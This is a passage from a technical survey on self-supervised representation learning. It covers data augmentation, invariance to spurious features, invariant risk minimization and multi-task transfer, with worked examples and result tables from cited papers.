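| new rendering, colours changed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| new rendering, positions changed | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

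Colour distortion does not change an object's class, so in the first row class should belong to C and the network should preserve it. The class score in that row was only 0.42, but adding small crops raised it to 1.00. Small crops alone gave 0.14, about what guessing among seven classes would achieve. In that case the network encoded the background colour perfectly and almost nothing else. Without colour distortion, two crops of one picture usually share a background colour, and the network can match many of them by that colour alone.

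The theorem rules out such shortcuts, so some of its assumptions must have failed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several ways this could have happened. Colour distortion produces colour combinations that the renderer never produces, and the network may use whatever stays constant in them instead of the class. Edits also tend to change several properties together, class is not a continuous variable, and real training only approximates the best solution. New renderings, which come much closer to the assumptions, preserved the class every time.

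They conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content, but the scores for the spotlight's position suggest otherwise. They chose the spotlight's position independently of the class, so it cannot be predicted from the class alone, yet it scored 0.93 in the row with perfect class recognition. The edits removed enough to make the network learn the class, but they left other information in the representation.

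### Equivalence classes instead of latent variables

Another approach avoids latent variables and relies only on which inputs the edits connect. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) treat two inputs as equivalent if they should have the same label in every later task, as a picture and its edited versions should. This sorts inputs into equivalence classes. The maximal invariant M(X) is the index of X's class, so two inputs have the same M exactly when they are equivalent.

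The family then consists of all tasks whose most likely label is the same for equivalent inputs. Every such label is a function of M, so M refines every task in the family. M is also one of these tasks, so it plays the role that C played above. If X determines C, and the edits can produce every value of S without altering C, then M is a numbering of the values of C. In the example X = C xor S, an edit to S turns X = 0 into X = 1, so both inputs belong to one class and M is constant. The definition therefore correctly excludes the task of predicting C from X.

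Their main theorem assumes that each input has one correct label, but an extension allows noisy labels. Suppose someone labeling pictures as dogs or cats mislabels 2% of those with pale backgrounds and 10% of those with dark ones. The most likely label is always correct, so the task belongs to the extended family. But it is not invariant in the stricter sense of Liu and colleagues or Mitrovic and colleagues, which requires the probability of every label, not just the most likely label, to stay the same when the background changes.

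A representation can support perfect predictions for the whole family exactly when it determines M, provided that the later predictor can be any function. Most researchers use a simple linear classifier, however, and often have few labels. Dubois and colleagues proved that a representation is then the best possible for the family if and only if it meets three conditions:

- A linear classifier can predict M from it.
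- Equivalent inputs have the same representation.
- The representations span at least K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of equivalence classes.

The number of dimensions affects which groupings of classes a linear classifier can separate. Suppose a two-dimensional representation puts four classes (cats, dogs, oranges and lemons) at the corners of a square. A linear classifier can identify each class, because a straight line can cut off any one corner. But if cats and dogs are at opposite corners, no straight line separates the animals from the fruit. In three dimensions the classes can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a plane can separate any grouping from the rest. The square would still satisfy block-identification because it loses no information, even though a linear classifier could not use all of it.

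The second condition matters when labels are scarce. If equivalent inputs have the same representation, a classifier that is right about one member of a class is right about all of them. It can still be wrong about every class missing from its labelled examples. For n labelled examples and K equally common classes, the expected error in the worst case is

(1 − 1/K)^n.

With 20 labelled examples, this is about 12% for 10 classes and 99.6% for 5,000. Stronger edits merge more inputs and reduce K, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making edits as strong as possible without changing any label that matters.

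This is hard to arrange with real edits. Saunshi and colleagues found that edited versions of different photographs almost never coincide. If the edits are the only evidence of equivalence, nearly every photograph forms a class of its own, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about new photographs. Very strong edits can instead make too many photographs equivalent. If a tight crop of a dog photograph and a tight crop of a cat photograph show the same patch of carpet, the two photographs become equivalent, and the family no longer includes telling dogs from cats. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach their ideal representations, but use those representations as a guide. They report that larger representations and a change to the last layers used in training raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, by 5 percentage points.

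### When nobody can make the pairs

Researchers can design edits for photographs, but in many data sets they cannot change S while holding C fixed. These data sets may instead contain natural pairs, such as two recordings of one event. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) warns that guarantees for designed edits do not automatically apply to such pairs. Researchers have to argue in each case that the paired observations share what the guarantees require.

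Information can also come from sources other than pairs. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) reduces 30 earlier results to one theorem with two requirements. The representation must preserve a known regularity in the data, and it must retain all the information in the latent variables that have this regularity. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorems, the regularity is that C has the same value in both views. Another possible regularity is that some latent variables have the same distribution in two data sets. A representation that meets both requirements then block-identifies those variables, provided no function involving the other variables shows the same regularity.

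The regularity does not have to come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues simulated three variables, where the first influences the second, which influences the third. They then replaced the second variable with unrelated values but kept the third dependent on the old ones, which makes no causal sense. The first and third variables kept the same distributions, and the method recovered them with R² of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for the second.

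*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses data from several domains, such as photographs and drawings. It requires the styles to vary enough between domains but, unlike much earlier work, does not require the latent variables to be statistically independent.

Several labelled tasks can also help. In Yao and colleagues' framework, the part of the latent variables that a group of tasks shares can serve as the regularity. But a family needs everything that any of its tasks uses, which may be much more than what they share.

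*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the latent variables that each known task needs, without edits or interventions. Suppose one task depends on a burger's taste and another on its size. A model whose latent variables are the sum and the difference of taste and size can reproduce the data perfectly, but it links each task to both variables. Zheng and colleagues proved that, without further restrictions, a model that fits the data links each task to at least as many latent variables as the task really depends on. If training also minimises the total number of links, the variables linked to a task are an invertible function of the ones it really needs. In the example, this favours separate variables for taste and size.

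The proof shows that every real link must have a counterpart in the model, up to a reordering of the variables. If the model has no more links than really exist, its links must therefore match the real ones up to that reordering. The proof assumes that the input determines all the latent variables and that the way a task depends on them varies enough from one example to another. The theorem's conditions also exclude a simpler alternative in which the model merges everything a task uses into a single number, as in the problem with one target above.

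In simulations where a fifth of the latent variables mattered to the task, the method recovered those variables well and mostly excluded the others. Zheng and colleagues also trained an image generator on pictures of cats with tasks such as "wearing a hat". With the restriction on links, changing a task's variables mostly changed the intended feature, whereas without it the colours changed too. They had to judge this by eye because the pictures' true latent variables are unknown. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, and they list the lack of results for small samples as a limitation.

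The guarantee covers only the training tasks. If a later task depends on the colour of the bun and no training task did, a representation that keeps only the variables for the training tasks will lack the colour. The full set of latent variables still contains it, but the theorem does not separate it from S.

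## When the spurious variable is correlated with the target

Both theorems assume a causal graph in which C and S are independent, which rules out the correlation that makes "crispy" a spurious pattern. Invariance still carries over from a finer task to a coarser one when C and S are correlated, but a predictor trained on data without interventions may fail once someone sets S.

For targets that are not a function of Y^R, the correlation can also prevent transfer, depending on where the correlation comes from.

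### Three sources of correlation

A common cause may influence both C and S, as the quality of a kitchen influences both its burgers and its fries. The resulting correlation is harmless if R(X) determines C, because S then adds nothing to the prediction.

The correlation does harm when R(X) leaves out a part of C that a later task needs. Suppose cold places have both snow and white animals, so that 90% of the animals photographed in snow have white coats, against 10% of those photographed on grass. Half of the photographs show snow, and the mix of species is the same in both places. A representation that records only the species and the background is invariant for species. A predictor that uses it to infer coat colour from the background is 90% accurate on the original photographs. If an editor puts every animal in the snow, the predictor labels every coat white and its accuracy falls to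 50%. The counterexamples in the section on shared graphs needed a representation that entangled C and S, but this one only needs a representation that keeps the background and leaves out the coat.

A common cause may also influence S and the target without going through C. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. If books attract cheerful reviewers, and people who buy books vote more generously, then positive reviews will get more helpful votes even if a positive tone doesn't make a review more helpful. Knowing C perfectly doesn't remove this correlation, because the tone carries information about the readers that C lacks.

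Sometimes the target influences S. For example, a clinic might use a better camera for patients a doctor has already diagnosed with a disease. Picture quality then provides information about the diagnosis, including any mistakes in it, that the patient's symptoms do not.

Selection can create a correlation between unrelated variables. Suppose the quality of burgers is unrelated to the quality of fries, but a website publishes all positive burger reviews and only those negative ones that mention soggy fries. If 1,000 reviews are divided equally among the four combinations of positive or negative review and crispy or soggy fries, the website publishes 750. All of the published reviews that mention crispy fries are positive, compared with half of those that mention soggy fries.

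When data are selected, it matters whether the intervention happens before or after selection. If an editor changes the published reviews so that they all describe crispy fries, two thirds of the reviews are still positive. If every kitchen makes crispy fries before the website chooses which reviews to publish, it publishes only positive ones. Even a constant representation then fails to be invariant, because the fries affect which reviews get into the data. The definitions are therefore reasonable only for interventions made after selection.

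### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a data set in which the target influences S. They started from the MNIST handwritten digits and put 0 to 4 in class 0 and 5 to 9 in class 1. They then flipped the class of a random 25% of the pictures to produce the label. Finally, they coloured each picture red or green according to its label, with some exceptions.

Let Y^R be the digit's class and Y_t the label. Suppose the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, with red for 1 and green for 0. R(X) records the digit's class and the colour. The table shows 1,000 pictures of digits in class 1.

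| Label | Red | Green | Both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_t = 1 | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Y_t = 0 | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Share with Y_t = 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

R(X) gives the digit's class with certainty, whatever the colour and however it was assigned, so it is invariant for Y^R. It is not invariant for Y_t under the definition of Liu and colleagues, who compare interventions with untouched data. The probability that Y_t = 1 is 0.96 for a red picture and 0.25 for a green one, but it becomes 0.75 for either colour if all the pictures are recoloured. Mitrovic and colleagues compare interventions with each other, and since red and green give the same probability under intervention, their comparison does not detect this failure.

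Here the picture's colour carries information about the label errors, which was not true of the randomly flipped labels in the section on shared graphs. Y^R still screens off Y_t from R(X) when we intervene on the colour, but not in the observational data, which is the reverse of the example with burger and fries sizes. If the colour had followed the digit's class instead of the label, the share would have been 0.75 for both colours in the observational data too, and the invariance would have carried over.

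The most accurate way to predict the label from the digit and the colour is to use the colour alone, which is right 90% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues also made a test set in which the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so the same rule's accuracy falls to 10%. Predicting from the digit alone would be right 75% of the time in both cases.

### Correcting for the correlation

If the colours have been recorded, a researcher can correct for them by weighting each picture in inverse proportion to how common its colour is among pictures with the same label. In the table, the 675 red pictures with label 1 count as 675/0.9 = 750, and the 75 green ones as 75/0.1 = 750. The pictures with label 0 count as 250 of each colour. The share with label 1 is then 0.75 for both colours, as it would be under an intervention.

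The same correction does harm when the correlation has another source. In the invented restaurant reviews, tasty burgers lead to a positive label 90% of the time, whatever the fries are like. If a researcher weights the reviews so that the fries are unrelated to the label, that figure becomes 76% with crispy fries and 96% with soggy ones. The fries depend on the kitchen, not the label, so the weighting creates a dependence between fries and label among reviews with tasty burgers. The right weights would make the fries independent of burger quality (C), but C is latent.

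Data from several environments can help identify the interventional distribution without such weights. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, separate measured variables whose mechanisms change between environments from those whose mechanisms stay the same. Their predictors estimate the target from the stable variables under an intervention that sets the changeable ones. They prove that data from several environments determine these predictors if there are no hidden common causes and every mechanism that can change does change somewhere in the training data. In some causal graphs the do-operator drops out, leaving an ordinary conditional distribution. When it does not, using every stable variable can give a larger worst-case error than using none, as they show in an example with binary variables.

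### Which independence to enforce

To train counterfactually invariant predictors, Veitch and colleagues use data that include S and penalise a dependence between the predictions and S that such predictors should not have. One penalty compares the distribution of predictions between values of S, and the other does so separately for each value of the label. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when the distributions are the same.

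The right penalty depends on the source of the correlation. The table shows which independences hold for a perfect copy of C when C does not determine the label exactly.

| Source of the correlation | C independent of S | C independent of S given Y | Y independent of S given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and S share a cause | no | no | yes |
| Y and S share a cause that bypasses C | yes | no | no |
| Y influences S | no | yes | no |
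| selection depends on Y and S | no | yes | no |
| Y influences C, and Y and S share a cause | no | yes | no |

The helpful votes belong in the second row. The quality of a review is unrelated to the generosity of its readers, so a good predictor should be independent of the tone. But among reviews with many votes, the poor ones probably had generous readers, which makes quality and tone dependent given the votes. A penalty applied separately to each label would therefore count against a perfect copy of C.

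Star ratings belong in the last row, since a reviewer forms an opinion of a film and then chooses words to express it. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, words that express approval will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies. A predictor required to have the same distribution for both genres would have to ignore some of those words. But among films with the same rating, those words are equally common in reviews of both genres.

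The kitchens belong in the first row, where neither penalty allows a perfect copy of C. The burgers are tasty in 80% of the reviews with crispy fries and in 20% of those with soggy fries, so making R(X) independent of the fries discards much of the information it could contain about the burgers. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when S shares a cause with the part of the text that S does not affect.

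Two tasks on the same inputs can therefore need different penalties. Veitch and colleagues used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the star rating as a stand-in for the tone S. They trained models to predict either whether readers found a review helpful, where the text influences the label, or whether the product had the tag "Clothing", where the product influences the text. For both tasks, they arranged the training data so that the label agreed with S 30% of the time. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predictions changed.

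In each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the model less sensitive to the swaps. But the penalty suited to helpfulness made the clothing-tag model more sensitive to them than it was without a penalty. The matching penalties also gave the best accuracy when the agreement between S and the label changed. At 80% agreement, the helpfulness model without a penalty did worse than chance.

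In another experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the review's score. Changing the marks altered 1.4% of the predicted labels under the matching penalty and at best 2.8% under the mismatched one. So a mismatched penalty can sometimes work, but here it also reduced accuracy. This is a problem for a family of tasks, because someone who trains on Y^R has to choose a penalty that suits Y^R, and a representation that satisfies it may have lost information needed to predict Y_t.

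Veitch and colleagues also proved a guarantee for new data in which only the spurious association has changed. If each label is as common as before, the best predictor among those whose output does not change with S is still the best of them on the new data. When the text influences the label and both share a hidden cause with S, the guarantee also requires that the hidden cause add to the text's effect on the label without altering it. The guarantee does not imply that a predictor that uses S would do worse.

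### Invariance across environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not require recorded values of S. It looks for representations that have one best predictor for all environments, and picks the one with the smallest total error. For the coloured digits, Arjovsky and colleagues used two training environments, in which the colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. A predictor that uses only the digit can be the best in both environments, unlike one that uses the colour.

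Solving this problem exactly would require finding the best predictor in every environment for each candidate representation. "Invariant Risk Minimization" therefore uses a penalty, in a version called IRMv1, instead of requiring the same predictor to be the best one in every environment. If multiplying all the predictions by a number close to 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the predictions are not the best possible there. The penalty grows with the square of the slope of the error with respect to this multiplier, measured at 1.

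This test is weaker than the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* works out an example in which the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The labels are −1 and 1. The table shows the prediction when the digit indicates 1, and the error (half the average squared difference between prediction and label) in a test environment where the colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

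| Method | Colour indicates 1 | Colour indicates −1 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scaling condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row satisfies the scaling condition exactly in both training environments, yet it relies on colour more than the predictor from ordinary training does. Adding environments does not always help, since the same paper proves that the condition can select a bad predictor even with infinitely many environments.

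Even the exact IRM condition does not guarantee that invariance on one task carries over to another. Suppose IRM is applied to the digit's true class Y^R instead of the noisy label Y_t. Because Y^R has no label noise, a representation that contains both the digit and the colour predicts it perfectly in every environment, and nothing in the IRM objective removes the colour. A predictor of Y_t trained on that representation with data from one environment will then simply repeat the colour.

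A representation may also be invariant across the training environments but not others. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in a linear model if the training environments differ in enough ways. For an input with d features and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them, the proof requires more than d − r + d/r environments. With 100 features, that is more than 100 environments if r is 10 and more than 52 if r is 50. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

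Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, show how a coincidence can mislead a learner without such a condition. In one of their examples, X1 influences X2, both influence X3, and the target is X2 + X3 plus noise. X1 affects X3 directly and also through X2. If these two effects cancel in every training environment, then a regression of the target on X1 always has a slope of 1, but the slope changes in the first environment where they don't cancel. (The paper names X2 as the misleading variable, but its equations give X1.)

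They settle for a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. If training and test environments are random draws from the same collection, a coincidence that holds in every one of many training environments will probably hold in the next one too. For linear models with n variables, they proved that a number of environments proportional to n⁴/δ is enough for approximate invariance to extend to a new environment with probability 1 − δ. The number need not grow with n if the interventions affect only a small, fixed set of variables that each have few causes. This guarantee covers ordinary variation between, say, hospitals or cities, but not a kind of intervention that the collection never includes.

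Avoiding S can also be a mistake when R(X) lacks some of the target's causes. In a simulation from *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, the target is the sum of an observed cause, an unobserved cause and noise. Another variable equals the unobserved cause minus the observed one, plus noise. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. This variable does not influence the target, but adding it to a predictor based on the observed cause reduces the expected squared error from 2 to 1.5, because it provides information about the unobserved cause.

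Adding noise with variance v to X raises the error of the predictor that uses X to 1.5 + v/4, so leaving X out gives a lower error once v exceeds 2. If instead the average of the unobserved cause rises by 2, the error is 2.5 with X and 6 without it. The paper proposes using only unlabeled inputs to choose the variables for each new environment. For example, extra noise in X can be detected from its higher variance. This can't work if two kinds of change affect the inputs in the same way but require different choices.

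### Experiments on digits and text

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* describes a method that learns which independence to enforce, which removes the need to know the source of the correlation. The method measures how badly a representation violates each of Wang and Veitch's three conditions, which require the distribution of R(X), of R(X) given the label, or of the label given R(X) to be the same across environments. The training penalty gives most weight to the condition the representation comes closest to satisfying. On simulated data with three environments and 5,000 examples, the method picked the right causal structure at least 95% of the time.

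The paper also reports an experiment on coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| the new method | 45.2% ± 10.0 |
| ordinary training | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| IRM | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE, a fixed penalty for each label | 10.3% ± 0.5 |

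The paper attributes IRM's low score to IRM enforcing the invariance condition for the wrong causal structure. That explanation is doubtful. Only the colouring differs between the environments, so a representation of the digit alone satisfies all three conditions, including IRM's. CIRCE, which enforces the condition the paper considers right, did worst and seems to have learned only the colour. The difference between IRM and ordinary training is also small compared with the variation between runs.

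The new method's advantage is larger, but its accuracy is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers also chose the penalty strength by its accuracy on the test environment, which is impossible without data from that environment. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, the new method averaged 64.3% with a fixed image network, against 62.2% for ordinary training. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested only on photographs, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. Statistical tests rejected all three conditions on every split of PACS, so real image collections may not fit any of the candidates.

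*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests IRM on text, where it did much better. The researchers created spurious features in three ways, by inserting tokens that depended on the label, by inserting tokens that shared a hidden cause with the label, and by selecting texts in which an existing feature agreed with the label. They did this for three tasks: judging whether book reviews were helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. The spurious feature's association with the label differed in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test.

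IRM beat ordinary training in all nine reversed tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For example, accuracy on book reviews with label-dependent tokens rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse because it discarded a feature that was still useful there.

The source of the correlation mattered little in these experiments. This is consistent with Veitch and colleagues, because their penalties compare values of S, whereas IRM compares environments. The researchers kept the classes equally common in every environment and changed only the spurious feature, so the relation between the rest of the text and the label stayed fixed for all three sources. IRM should succeed under these conditions. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which leaves less room for solutions that satisfy the penalty without being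 invariant.

A less artificial test used short biographies to distinguish between two professions, with gender as the spurious variable. The person's gender was the one typical of their profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.35% to 78.78%. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

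The influence of actors' names was harder to remove. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on the original reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A language model already associates these names with certain kinds of film, so suppressing them may also suppress useful information. All of these experiments train and test on the same target, so they don't test whether invariance on one task transfers to others.

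### Enough data but too much computation

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* whether a method might fail even when the data contain enough information. They start from a problem in which the target depends on a weighted sum of a few features among many. They assume that no fast algorithm can find this sum, although searching through all the candidates would find it. They then add a spurious feature to each example, equal to the target times a number that differs between environments, plus noise. This feature predicts the target more strongly in some environments than in others.

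The stable weighted sum then has the best score when candidates are scored higher for better prediction and lower for variation between environments. An exhaustive search can find it from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but takes exponential time. Even with only two environments, a fast algorithm that found the sum from the same data would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

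The theorem depends on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it by the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but they do not derive it from the conjecture that this problem is hard. The hardness also has little to do with the spurious feature, which anyone can detect by comparing its covariance with the target in two environments. The hard part is finding the features that do predict the target. The result therefore shows that, in the worst case, a hard search can stay hard even with several environments. Zhou and colleagues also list favourable cases where fast methods work, such as when the correlations of spurious features visibly change between environments and those of the stable features do not.

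In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. The standard setting had 20 features, 4 of them stable, so there were only 4,845 possible sets to search. The simulations therefore illustrate the trade-off between data and computation but do not test the hardness assumption.

The size of the difference between environments also matters. In the main model, no amount of data identifies the stable features if the environments are identical. Otherwise, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. In simulations, increasing the difference from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features that a method correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%. When environments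 are nearly alike, adding a clearly different one may therefore help more than collecting thousands more examples from the existing ones.

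## When tasks disagree about what is spurious

Both theorems assume that a single spurious variable S is irrelevant to every task in the family. This assumption fails for the sentence "Tasty burgers and crispy fries". For the opinion of the burgers, "tasty" is the core part and "crispy" is spurious, but for the opinion of the fries the roles are reversed. When the burgers are the target, Liu and colleagues assign every word except "tasty" to S. That is right for the burgers, but S then includes "crispy", which is the core part for the fries.

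Suppose reviewers like the fries exactly when they are crispy. If an editor writes "crispy" into every review, the probability of a positive fries label becomes 1, and if the editor writes "soggy", it becomes 0. A representation that ignores the fries has the same output either way, so the distribution of the fries label given that output must change. Even a constant representation fails, although it is invariant for any target that S does not influence. Counterfactual invariance to the fries, which is the strongest guarantee available for the burgers task, therefore ensures that invariance fails on the fries task.

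The theorem for refinements still holds, but its premise fails here. A label that records both opinions refines both tasks, but when the editor controls the fries, a representation can be invariant for that label only vacuously. Instance discrimination, which gives every training picture its own number, has the same problem. If an edit turns a red car blue, the picture keeps its number, so the number no longer determines the colour. Once the data include edited pictures, instance discrimination refines only the tasks whose labels the edits do not change.

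One could instead define S as whatever no task in the family needs. For the burgers and the fries, that leaves little more than the word "and", and adding tasks can shrink S but never enlarge it. Invariance to the word "and" does not stop a program from judging the burgers by the fries. In general, a small S lets a program use information on one task that is core only for another. Enlarging S to prevent this would deprive some tasks of information they need.

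Programs for aspect-based sentiment analysis can avoid the choice because their input specifies which aspect to judge, but a representation computed before the question is known cannot. One model that Xing and colleagues tested, for example, receives the sentence together with the aspect term, so it can ignore "crispy" when the term is "burgers" and use it when the term is "fries".

### What augmentation removes

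Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how much information a network loses when training treats orientation as spurious. They trained networks with MoCo, a contrastive method, on about 125,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. They then froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its output, one to name the object and one to identify which of four orientations the photograph was in.

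| Training | Orientation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo with both versions rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC, with a separate space for rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |
| training with object labels | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Random guessing would get orientation right 25% of the time, so adding rotations removed about half of the network's advantage over guessing. The rotations didn't help the network name objects either.

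In the third row, both versions of a photograph have the same orientation, so nothing in the training forces the network to ignore orientation, yet accuracy barely recovered. LooC (described below) also trains the network to distinguish between differently rotated versions of one photograph, and its accuracy was much higher. A network may therefore fail to keep information that its training task never requires, even when nothing forces it to discard that information.

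In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) compared three networks trained with MoCo on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The first used only spatial edits (crops and horizontal flips), the second only appearance edits (colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur), and the third the standard mixture of both. The table gives accuracy for the first two tests and R² for the others, and includes results for a network with random weights.

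| Test | Random weights | Spatial edits | Appearance edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| flower species | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| facial landmarks (300W) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| body pose | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

After training on appearance edits, the network was no better at recognising flowers than one with random weights. After training on spatial edits, it was worse than a network with random weights at locating the corners of eyes and mouths in 300W. The standard mixture of edits, which researchers had tuned mainly on object recognition, worked well for flowers, but performance on 300W dropped considerably. Ericsson and Gouk conclude that tasks involving pose benefit from appearance edits. The results for faces support this, but for body pose the difference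 between 0.24 and 0.25 is smaller than the variation between test splits.

The edits usually weaken information without erasing it. On Causal3DIdent, the rendered pictures described earlier, the network trained on appearance edits still predicted the object's colour with an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the network trained on spatial edits. For the spotlight's colour, the figures were 0.22 and 0.91. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) describe such partial losses mathematically in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* A task's posterior gives the probability of a label for each input. They measure how much of this function the representation captures, and prove that this share controls how well a simple classifier performs with few labelled examples.

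More recent work mostly accepts that no set of edits suits every task. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) works backwards from a desired representation to the edits that would produce it, for certain mathematically tractable models. This helps only people who know which representation they want. *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions* (2026) notes that changing colours does harm when the task is to identify bird species, ripeness or material, and that spatial edits remove the location that object detection requires. It proposes learning from changes over time instead of using augmentation.

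There is also evidence that augmentation can preserve information. *SEIS* (2026) measures equivariance, which means that a representation changes predictably when the input is transformed and so keeps information about the transformation. In networks trained to classify labeled photographs, adding affine edits such as rotations raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. A likely reason is that training with labels only requires the network to give an edited picture the same label, while contrastive learning pushes the representations of the original and edited pictures together.

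### Separate spaces for separate invariances

Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), the method of Xiao and colleagues, attaches several small networks, called heads, to one shared network. One head has to give all edited versions of a photograph the same output. The rotation head has to match only versions rotated by the same angle, and it treats the same photograph at another angle as a different photograph. Heads for colour and texture work the same way. Because these heads need orientation, colour and texture, the shared network must retain all three. Someone with a new task can use the shared network's output or join the outputs of all the heads.

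On iNaturalist, a test with 1,010 species, joined heads for colour and rotation scored 46.1%, compared with 36.2% for ordinary MoCo. Separating the spaces accounted for less than half of that gain. In another comparison, Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo several heads and the same three kinds of edit as their own method. MoCo scored 43.4% and their method 45.9%, so the separation added about 2.5 points, although it matters far more for a task like orientation.

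Ericsson and Gouk's simpler remedy was to train the three networks separately and join their outputs. The combination scored 0.81 on flowers and 0.65 on the 300W landmarks, close to the best single network on both. Joining three networks all trained on the standard mixture gave 0.83 and 0.52, so the larger size of the combined representation doesn't explain the result for landmarks.

Later methods try to get the same benefit from a single network. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) sends the network's output through a set of small expert networks to produce one invariant and one equivariant representation. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) separates the two by depth, with invariance in the final layer and equivariance in an intermediate layer that still has a spatial layout. In that paper's experiments,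 moving the equivariance objectives of earlier methods from the final layer to an intermediate one also made those methods more accurate.

Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)*, study weather recognition, where rain streaks, fog and reflections are the signal rather than a nuisance. Their network has a content branch, trained to ignore changes in appearance, and a style branch, trained to represent them. On a weather test, the style branch had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 97%. The content branch scored 90%, about the same as the 91% of MoCo-v3, a newer version of MoCo. A representation trained to ignore appearance can still recognise most weather, and the style branch recognises much of the rest.

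### Adding invariance after training

Another way to avoid the conflict is to leave the general representation unchanged and add invariance only when a task requires it. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) freeze a trained network and attach a small adapter network with one hidden layer. The adapter has to give a picture and its edited versions nearly the same output, while almost preserving the distances between the representations of unedited pictures.

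They tested this with DINO, a network trained without labels, on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The adapter raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 71% to 94% on photographs rotated by arbitrary angles, and from 58% to 86% on noisy photographs. Adapters trained with a standard contrastive objective badly distorted the original representation and gave worse results.

Since the original network does not change, one user can attach an adapter that removes orientation while another reads orientation from the same network. But an adapter cannot recover information that the network discarded during training, such as the colour of a flower. This is a reason to train the original network with few invariances and add the rest later.

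### When one task exploits another's evidence

Preserving everything, even in separate spaces, creates the opposite problem, because a classifier can still use features that are spurious for its task. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of the fully invariant head, then gave it the output of the texture head as well. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 78.5% to 80.3%, but on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage it fell from 48.0% to 44.1%. The classifier used texture because it was available and helped in training.

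*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in joint training, where one network learns several tasks at once. If one task is to recognise cows and another to recognise landscapes, the shared representation has to include the background. If most cows in the training data stand in pastures, the part of the network that recognises cows may use the background too.

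They prove this for two tasks with equally common positive and negative labels. Let m be the probability that the two labels agree. Let a be the strength of the evidence about the burgers and b the strength of the evidence about the fries, with negative values for unfavourable evidence. If the evidence follows normal distributions, the log-odds of a positive label for the burgers are

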